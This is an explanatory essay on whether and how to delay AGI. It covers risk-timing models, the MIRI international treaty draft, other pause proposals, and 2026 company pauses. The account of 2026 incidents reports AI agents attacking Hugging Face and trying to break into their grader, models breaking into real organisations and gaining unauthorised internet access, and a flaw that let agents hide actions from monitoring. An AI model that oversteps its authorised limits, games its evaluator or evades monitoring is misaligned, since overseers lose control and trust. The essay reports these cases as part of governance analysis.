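Progress may also slow down as researchers run out of easy problems. If the risk fell by 10% a year for five years and by 1% a year after that, it would be about 30% when the slowdown came. Each further year would remove only 0.3 percentage points, so launching then would be best for people now alive, despite the 30% risk, while waiting more than a century longer would be best for civilization. These figures exclude the chance that the restraint fails first.

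Carlsmith concludes that a wise, well-coordinated civilization would wait at least a few years, and perhaps quite a bit longer. But he criticises advocates who would hold AI back even if the risk were 1% or less, and who don't ask how quickly it is falling. If waiting a year cut the risk from 1% to 0.9%, the reduction would roughly offset what civilization loses from the delay, but it would be far too small to offset what living people lose.

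The other risks may also change over time. Waiting becomes more dangerous if weaker AI helps people make biological weapons, and less dangerous if it helps doctors save lives. Superintelligence might also create new dangers, in which case people lose less by delaying it.

### Why dath ilan can wait longer

If dath ilan has Earth's death rate, about 7.5 million of its billion people die each year. It preserves all but about a hundred of them, and their chance of revival is 97%, according to its markets. The expected permanent loss is about 225,000 people a year, or 0.02% of the population, compared with 0.75% without preservation. If the risk from AI started at 50% and fell by a tenth each year, people now alive could wait about 52 years instead of 19.

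Even this exaggerates how much delay harms them. Much of the remaining 3% presumably covers futures in which AGI or some other disaster destroys civilization, which would kill the living too. The preserved also don't age, so another decade does them little harm unless their storage fails. After a century there would be about 750 million of them. Delay still means surveillance, slow computers, and years apart for families in dath ilan. Another catastrophe could also kill the living and destroy the preserved together.

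Earth can't yet make the same trade. Carlsmith points out that even a 50% chance of revival would reduce the harm of dying by at most half, and he thinks the real chance is well below that. As he understands it, cryonics providers such as Alcor haven't shown that their methods preserve the information in the connections between brain cells. A chemical method can preserve those connections, but Alcor doesn't use it. Better medicine could have a similar effect to cryonics. Bostrom gives the example of people becoming confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years. A 50-year wait would then lead to about as many deaths among people alive today as a ten-year wait does now.

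### What can researchers learn without stronger AI?

Researchers can develop theory, study existing models, and test methods of controlling them, but they can't check whether those methods would work on a system that nobody has built. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety research goes much faster once AGI exists and researchers can study it before releasing it widely. In most of his scenarios, research cuts the risk by 5% or 10% a year before AGI. After AGI, the rate is 70% a year for about four months and then 25% a year for another year. Those 16 months would nearly halve the risk. At the pre-AGI rates, that would take six to 13 years.

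He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it. But the rates are assumptions, and the plan works only if people can keep a finished AGI contained while they study it. Dath ilan's leaders would consider a pause at that stage too late.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a model in which pausing earlier is usually better. At the start of a period of rapid AI progress, a month's pause raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 12%, for example from 50% to 56%. The benefit then shrinks, and after about 16 months a pause does more harm than good, because the existing AI is already dangerous and research has less future danger to prevent. Moving computing power from AI development to safety research more than doubles the initial benefit, but extends the period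 in which pausing helps by less than a month. Later pauses can be better if stronger models make safety research much more productive, as Bostrom expects.

Carlsmith wants to use the time mainly for alignment research on real AI systems, with AI doing much of the work, because human researchers are scarce and slow. A halt that allowed this would have to leave researchers with capable models and enough chips to run them. Dath ilan's researchers rely on theory instead.

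### Making people smarter

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that today's researchers could solve alignment even with more time. They propose using the time to produce people smarter than any living genius, perhaps through genetic engineering, and letting them solve it.

Scientists would first have to find out how to raise human intelligence safely, and nobody has yet shown that they can edit an embryo safely even to prevent one disease. The enhanced children would then have to grow up, learn the field and do the research. Carlsmith expects the whole process to take more than a decade, and if the method works only on embryos, 30 years would be optimistic.

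At Carlsmith's rates, at least a fifth of the people now alive would die during a 30-year wait, and there would be about a 3% risk of some other catastrophe. Waiting could still be worthwhile if AI is as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares think. If the enhanced researchers reduced the risk from AI from 95% to 50%, a living person's chance of reaching a safe superintelligence would rise from 5% to about 40%. But if that risk were only 20% to begin with, living people would gain nothing from waiting, even if the researchers eliminated it.

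Copying human brains into software might be faster in the end, because the copies could run at high speed and in large numbers. Carlsmith thinks this technology is still far off and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. AI could speed up the research, but he expects safe AI researchers to arrive before brain copying does. Enhanced or copied people might also seek power, much as people fear AI would. Greater intelligence may not be enough to solve alignment, since even dath ilan's researchers haven't solved it.

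### What should end the wait?

A mathematical proof of safety would be the strictest condition for ending the wait. It would require a mathematical definition of what makes an AI safe in the real world, which nobody knows how to write. If finding a proof took a century, nearly everyone now alive would die first, and on Carlsmith's figure civilization would face about a 10% risk of some other catastrophe. He warns that such high standards can lead people to wait too long.

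Scientific consensus is easier to reach, but somebody has to decide whose opinion counts and how much disagreement to allow. The 2015 gene-editing summit made consensus a condition without settling either question. Requiring nearly every expert to agree could let a few pessimists block a safe AGI, but a simple majority might approve a dangerous one.

Carlsmith prefers staged approval. Developers would have to show that each new system was safe enough before building it, and approval of one system would not lift the restraint on more capable ones. Regulators could change the standard as they learned more, or if illegal projects were catching up. This avoids making everything depend on one decision, but it requires good tests and, under a treaty, an approval body that rival states trust.

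Bostrom also favours letting test results determine how long to wait, although the tests he models are weak. A system with a 20% risk of catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time, while one with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time. Regulators could use such tests to reject a very dangerous system, but they would struggle to tell these two apart. They would also have to be willing to act on the results.

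Any of these conditions could accidentally become a permanent ban. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. If those people are usually neither very old nor very sick, they also have less to lose from another delay than many of the people they decide for.

### Would never building AGI be a catastrophe?

Carlsmith thinks deciding never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake, though he doubts that any ban would work well enough to make that possible. Bostrom responds to the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" by pointing out that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. Giving up superintelligence forever could also mean losing most of what humanity might achieve, which many philosophers count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies early.

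Some people think a life of about 70 years is enough, so they would see less loss in giving up a much longer one. Bostrom disagrees, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. That suggests old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show that they would accept a large risk to everyone else's life to do so.

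People might also get many of AGI's benefits from AI tools. The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants to build these instead of AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous all at once. Carlsmith expects the tools to fall further short of AGI's benefits than Aguirre hopes, but they could still cure diseases and make other catastrophes less likely.

If the risk of some other catastrophe stayed at 0.1% a year forever, civilization would last 1,000 years on average. If people managed to halve that risk every century without superintelligence, civilization would have about an 87% chance of lasting indefinitely. On that assumption, giving up AGI wouldn't doom humanity, though the future might be much poorer than it could have been. Society could also change its mind later, but that wouldn't help anyone who had died in the meantime.

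## What would an international halt to AI development require?

No world government exists that could order a halt, so rival states would have to agree to one, and each would want proof that the others had stopped. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI have drafted such an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains 15 articles, with the reasons for each and the earlier treaties it draws on.

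The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could add members later and could act only when all members agreed. A technical body under the Council would track chips and coordinate inspections, and either government could veto its decisions.

The agreement bans superintelligence, which the drafters define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can predict which training run would produce such a system, so most of the rules apply to much weaker AI. The drafters want to stop progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

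### Limits on training and chips

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as much to train its V3 model, and the largest known training run used about 500 times as much. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models but couldn't train them much further. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly because methods will probably have improved by the time a treaty takes effect. The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

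Governments would have 120 days to bring every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Companies could leave large data centres where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to do 10²² FLOP and two years to do 10²⁴.

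Inspectors at these facilities would have to distinguish running an existing model, which would be allowed, from training a new one. They could install cameras, measure power use, and repeat some of the declared computations to see whether the results match. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training with the methods of 2025 needs much faster connections than running a model does. If the inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

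The drafters judged in August 2025 that existing models weren't obviously capable enough to help much in creating superintelligence, so inspectors could mostly ignore what people used them for. If governments wait until models can do much of the research themselves, inspectors will have to monitor that use too, which is harder and more intrusive.

### Limits on research

The agreement would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on better AI chips and on methods for spreading a training run across many small sites. An international office would decide which of this work to forbid and which to allow under supervision. Members couldn't fund, teach or publish the forbidden research, but scientists could continue to develop AI for particular uses, such as discovering drugs.

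American nuclear law is one proposed precedent for restricting AI research. Since 1946, the United States has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. A similar rule for AI would affect many more people, because much of the relevant knowledge is already public and companies use it every day.

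### Inspections, and how the halt would end

Any member could request an inspection of a suspicious site. If the Council agreed, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, though it would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. Because the Council would decide by consensus, the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. This is a serious weakness because those two countries most need to check each other.

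Scher and colleagues would partly compensate for it by letting both governments run their own intelligence operations and see everything the technical body learns. Members would promise not to hide sites from each other's satellites. They would also have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, and companies couldn't enforce contracts that forbade employees to report violations.

The agreement has no end date, but members would review it every three years. The drafters suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years and experts agree that their methods work. They also suggest requiring strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. None of these conditions appears in the treaty's articles. The Council would have to agree to any amendment, so either government could keep the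 halt going forever by refusing.

A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. It is hard to see who could make the United States or China do this.

### Other proposals

In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Under the second condition, the ban would remain even after scientists had solved alignment if the public still objected. Scher and colleagues present their agreement as one way to implement such a prohibition.

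*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, has three phases. In the first, countries pass laws and set up institutions to stop the development of AI that people can't control. These measures are meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, which is a target, not a prediction of how long alignment will take. The second phase adds international institutions to keep the restrictions from collapsing under rivalry between states. The third uses AI to help humanity flourish.

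*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes building AI tools instead of AGI, and sets no date for reconsidering this. The essay's website gives as examples a program that bids in auctions, which is autonomous but not general, and AlphaGo, which is extremely good at the board game Go but narrow. Aguirre suggests capping training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI limit, so companies could keep improving their models for a while.

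In July 2026, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors proposed slowing AI development. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents their scenario, Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the main methods as slowing research, making AI companies more transparent, and spreading power among more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, describe a verified deal that bans runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. Developers then proceed cautiously for about a decade.

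Plan A may make cheating less tempting than a complete halt would. A secret project gains little if legal projects are still ahead of it, but if everyone else has stopped, it could soon have the most advanced AI in the world. But under Plan A, the legal projects keep moving towards superintelligence, so their supervisors have to recognise when to slow down further.

### Could a country hide its chips?

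Intelligence agencies can easily find data centres with 100,000 H100s, because these sites are large and use a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think agencies could probably also find sites with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. The limit of 16 is therefore far below what a foreign agency could reliably detect, so enforcing it depends on each government searching its own territory honestly.

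At the speed the drafters assume, 1,000 hidden H100s could reach the 10²⁴ limit in 12 days. Matching the largest known training run would take them 16 years, while 10,000 H100s would need about 19 months. A small hidden cluster could therefore exceed the limit quickly, but it couldn't catch up with the frontier soon unless its owners had better methods.

The number of chips that inspectors miss matters more than the percentage they find. If they found 99.9% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 20,000 would still be missing. A government that gathered those in one place could match the largest known training run in less than ten months.

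Governments could look for the missing chips by searching sales records and questioning the technicians who build data centres. A project with 20,000 chips would also employ people who might report it. In 2025 the drafters doubted that any large secret government AI facilities existed yet, which is a good reason to start tracking chips early, even without an agreement to halt.

### Could anyone check a ban on research?

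Scher and colleagues assume that better methods cut the compute needed for a given AI capability to a third each year. If that continued, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 H100s to a single H100 in about two and a half years. Eventually governments would have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues consider this morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, so they want to restrict the research itself.

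The drafters think this is feasible partly because few people do the most important work. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the leading models. Governments could interview these people, track their jobs, and place auditors in the organisations most likely to cheat. Governments could also pay the researchers to do something else, as an international centre did for Soviet weapons scientists after the Cold War. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the drafters admit that an entirely new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

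Carlsmith expects that a government could enforce such a ban on its own citizens much more easily than it could check whether a rival was obeying it. American agencies might become confident that China wasn't building new data centres, but they could hardly rule out a small, state-sponsored team working on algorithms with chips that had escaped monitoring. He thinks the surveillance needed to rule that out would be much scarier than anything needed to control chips.

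None of the drafters' measures fully solves this problem. Inspectors would check that approved training runs used only methods on an approved list, but a government with a secret method would keep it out of those runs. The technical body would also test whether newly trained models were still becoming more capable. These tests could reveal that methods had improved in the open, but they wouldn't detect a method that was kept well hidden.

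### What about countries that refuse to join?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Members of the agreement would refuse to sell AI chips or advanced chipmaking equipment to non-members. Countries that joined could keep their chips, buy more, and use them for permitted purposes. This would be a strong incentive for most countries to join, because hardly any can make advanced chips themselves. It would also give members more leverage than countries have over nuclear weapons, since North Korea could make its own plutonium after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

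Taiwan is a special problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China doesn't recognise it as a state. The drafters suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan isn't a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it follows the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

### Would enforcement lead to war?

If sanctions and diplomacy fail, members could take "Protective Actions", such as sabotaging computers, seizing chips, and bombing data centres. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. It couldn't use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

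The agreement presumes that any unauthorised AI development above the training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. In principle, a country could be attacked over a training run only a third as large as DeepSeek's, although members are supposed to use force only as a last resort. A member could also attack before the Council reviews the action. Since the Council needs consensus, it presumably couldn't condemn an American or Chinese attack unless the attacker agreed.

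Scher and colleagues argue that governments would use force anyway if they thought their survival was at stake, and that clear rules would deter cheating and limit abuse. Their argument is reasonable for members, but a country outside the agreement hasn't promised not to retaliate and may have nuclear weapons. Carlsmith worries that a war between great powers could itself endanger humanity's future. Using force can also end inspections, as it did in Iran.

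Governments could make force less necessary by giving each other ways to stop a cheater. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's large chip clusters that could permanently disable them. Chips could also be designed to stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. Or governments could put important data centres in other countries, which could seize them if the agreement broke down. These measures would need secure technology that doesn't fully exist yet, and each country would have to accept that its rival could shut down part of its economy.

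Some people hope that fear of sabotage could restrain AI development even without a treaty, because no country would risk building something its rivals would immediately attack. Carlsmith thinks this arrangement would be dangerously unstable, since it would work only until somebody developed a good defence.

### Who would control the enforcers?

The agreement would give two governments authority over a technology used worldwide. Other countries could attend meetings and suggest amendments, but they would have no vote unless the Council admitted them. At home, governments would gain new reasons to monitor computers and researchers, and authoritarian ones might use this monitoring against their critics.

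Scher and colleagues answer that continuing the race would be worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This comparison is convincing only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and somebody can control it. To someone who doubts either, the agreement's dangers would come sooner and are much more certain.

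Carlsmith worries most about plans that combine AI development into a single project, or that rely on one country with overwhelming military power to enforce the rules. Within a country, a regulator can approve a product without making it, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. This separation is much harder between countries because there is no neutral regulator that rival countries trust. The MIRI agreement would at first avoid the worst version of the problem Carlsmith describes, since nobody would be building advanced AI. The problem would return if the halt ended with one international project.

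Democracies could also lose by slowing down. The drafters admit that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI. Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that restraint might help authoritarian countries catch up, and he considers a permanent dictatorship armed with AI a danger they can't ignore. Plan A aims to spread power more widely, but each additional company or country with advanced AI could break the rules.

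### Would safety reviews reveal secrets?

Before approving a new system, reviewers need to know how its developers built it. A company can reasonably expect its own government to keep its methods from competitors, but an American company would be much less willing to show them to an international body with Chinese staff. Carlsmith points out that leaked methods could help the secret projects the agreement was meant to prevent, so each review might shorten how long the restraint could last.

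The MIRI agreement has less of this problem because it bans the most advanced training. Developers doing smaller runs would still have to show inspectors all their code and data, but they would be using methods already on an approved list. Inspectors could look at the data only under supervision and couldn't take copies away. The problem would be much worse under Plan A or the staged approval that Carlsmith prefers, because both allow developers to keep improving their systems.

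One proposal is to stop keeping AI research secret. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a response to Plan A, supports this because people could then learn which research is dangerous and stop doing it. Carlsmith thinks sharing might give little away if companies can't keep their methods from spies anyway, but he expects the leading country's security officials to find the idea very hard to accept. They would be giving up their country's advantage while unsure whether the agreement would last. He also mentions using AI to check safety claims without revealing the details, though nobody has shown that this would satisfy rival governments.

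### How long could it last?

Carlsmith thinks a halt could work for a few years but probably not for decades, in large part because algorithmic research is difficult to restrict. He expects the first few years to be the most valuable anyway, because researchers would solve the easiest alignment problems first.

Every proposal with a stated timescale involves a delay of more than a few years. Plan A would delay superintelligence by ten years and *A Narrow Path* by 20, while the MIRI drafters want governments to be ready to wait for decades. The drafters accept that a five-year delay might reduce the risk substantially, but they don't think anyone can be confident it would be enough. If Carlsmith is right, Plan A is the most realistic of the three, although it would be the most demanding for the people who review safety.

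All of this requires much more political will than existed when the drafters wrote the agreement. They said that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt. They suggest that governments start with joint declarations and secure communication between officials, then notify each other of large training runs and test verification methods, before agreeing to any limits. Carlsmith thinks governments might do far more if AI began to change the world visibly. He repeats Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with the Second World War, when the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money.

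### What replaces dath ilan's conditions?

Dath ilan's leaders hide the danger and rely on people's trust. The proposals for Earth start with a public warning, and those that explain how to enforce a ban assume that countries distrust each other and rely on mutual inspection. Openness makes inspection easier because inspectors and whistleblowers know what to look for.

None of the proposals has a substitute for dath ilan's cryonics, so the table leaves it out.

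| Dath ilan | MIRI agreement | *A Narrow Path* | Aguirre | 2025 Statement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World government | American and Chinese council, with others joining | National laws, then international institutions | National rules and international agreements | Not specified | Joint American and Chinese regulation |
| Danger kept secret | Public treaty | Public plan for policymakers | Public essay | Public petition | Public scenario |
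| Trust in the Keepers | Inspectors, whistleblowers and rival intelligence agencies | International oversight | Chips that report their location and use | Not specified | Verified deal and more open companies |
| AGI research in a secret project | Research towards superintelligence restricted everywhere | No AI that people can't control | AI tools instead of AGI | No development of superintelligence | Slower, supervised development |
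| Wait until alignment is solved | Wait for proven methods and expert agreement | Aim for 20 years | No date | Wait for scientific consensus and public support | Delay superintelligence until 2040 |

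## Have AI companies and governments held back so far?

AI companies carried on with their work in 2023, when campaigners first asked for a pause. In 2026, the companies stopped some of their own work several times, and most of their leaders called for a slower pace.

### The 2023 letter

In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories wanted every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and they wanted governments to impose the pause if the laboratories didn't agree to it quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk.

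No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that his company wasn't yet training GPT-5, but he didn't promise to delay it in response to the letter. Musk launched a competing AI company, xAI, in July.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them for alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But the signatories of that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause wanted companies to use the time to agree on safety rules that independent experts would audit. Amodei now wants something very similar, so the pause might have been useful even if alignment researchers had learned little.

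### Anthropic's promise to pause

Later in 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped this promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would overtake it and the world might be less safe.

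A player in a stag hunt reasons this way when he expects the others to race. The new policy still leaves room for a pause when Anthropic is far ahead and has least to lose by pausing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, describes another Anthropic pledge, from June 2026, to slow down only if every rival did the same. The blogger called it a pledge "that never has to be kept", because one of the rivals would always refuse. Conditional promises could still support an agreement, but only if each company could check what the others were doing.

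### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They also tried to break into the program that was grading them.

OpenAI responded by pausing some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company stopped this training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Six days after restarting it, the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

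Anthropic had a similar problem when its models broke into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, it disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any other use of them that involved tools. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security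 concerns*, and training resumed on 1 October.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The longest of these training pauses was Anthropic's, and it didn't follow an incident. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the main run in which a model learns from its data, because it wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him saying that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*,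 reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

All these pauses are much shorter than the seven months that biologists put off their recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s. OpenAI's September pause lasted about as long as it took to repair the security flaws. The company could fix those without learning how to make a model that won't try to escape, which is the much harder problem that dath ilan is waiting to solve.

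### Has anyone given up a lead?

The best candidate for an example of restraint is Anthropic's delayed release of its Mythos model. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, Anthropic sacrificed sales and reputation. But a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research, so delaying a release doesn't necessarily slow the development of the next model.

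Delaying pretraining is closer to what advocates of restraint want. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts their lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If the Chinese companies carried on at full speed, a six-week delay would cut that lead by 12% to 23%. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, including two new models on 9 November.

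OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", but outsiders can't easily estimate how large it was. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also decided not to sell shares to the public this year while its safety efforts continued. That could be a bigger sacrifice than losing 11 days of training, though companies postpone share sales for many reasons.

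There isn't yet good evidence that either company has fallen behind a rival because it held back. They are also the two companies that could hold back with the least risk of falling behind. Alberto thinks it will be hard for anyone else to catch up with them (*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

Outsiders also have to take the companies' word for most of this. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see it begin. But the company mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blogger believes Anthropic did postpone something.

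Independent evaluators could help. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give some of them the same access as employees. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that neither company has fully kept this promise, because both want to protect their trade secrets. Even limited access has been useful. The AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this when they published their findings in October.

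### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about the prospect of AI automating AI research. They warned that capabilities could soon advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

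Amodei went further on 12 September, writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet. He proposed that companies admit evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that those countries' governments seek an agreement with China. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

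The leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind quickly supported him. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the four biggest laboratories endorsing a slower pace within nine hours. Altman said, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic. He implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and said Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

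None of these leaders has asked for a halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are great, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. Thezvi doubts that the company would notice in time. He also wants Amodei to answer a more useful question: whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states wouldn't apply in that case, but his other two reasons would.

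In the same essay, Amodei proposes a law with five parts, including speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human guidance. Anthropic is trying a weak version of these limits. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. Researchers can also keep using the previous model, so the rule will probably delay their work by less than 14 days. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

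On the same day, OpenAI published a more surprising proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They think even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The limits would rise as safety measures improved and people became more capable. OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. Taken literally, this is a reason for restraint that could remain even after alignment is solved.

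OpenAI suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and plans to publish its own results. This would give companies a number to compare, but it could miss large improvements, because training after the main run can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. Altman calls the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

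### What have governments accepted?

President Trump rejected the slowdown within days of Amodei's September essay. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax" and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter."

Trump has been more willing to let companies supervise themselves. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, as the title of AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) indicates. In August, the White House also had a plan to vet the most advanced models before their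 wide release. Siegler thought in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) that this might slow the companies in practice, though there was no formal agreement to pause.

China's official position was also hostile. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Amodei had given Chinese officials some reason to think so, because he wanted the United States to keep its export controls while both countries slowed down. Even so, after Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on advanced AI, though neither agreed to build less capable systems.

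The United States may be able to slow down without China's agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. If American companies kept new models to themselves for longer, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

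This argument is a good answer to politicians who assume that any slowdown would let China win the race, but only for a modest slowdown. A follower who could no longer copy would still make progress, and would catch up if the halt lasted long enough. The New Indian Express describes a model of two competitors in which the one behind speeds up when the leader pauses. In that model, restricting the follower's chips doesn't solve the problem, and the follower stops only when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe.

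Governments have so far restricted AI products more readily than AI development. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk. But the act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so a company could keep training a model that it couldn't sell in Europe. California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and a similar law takes effect in New York in January 2027. These laws might make a company more careful, but they don't limit how capable its models can be.

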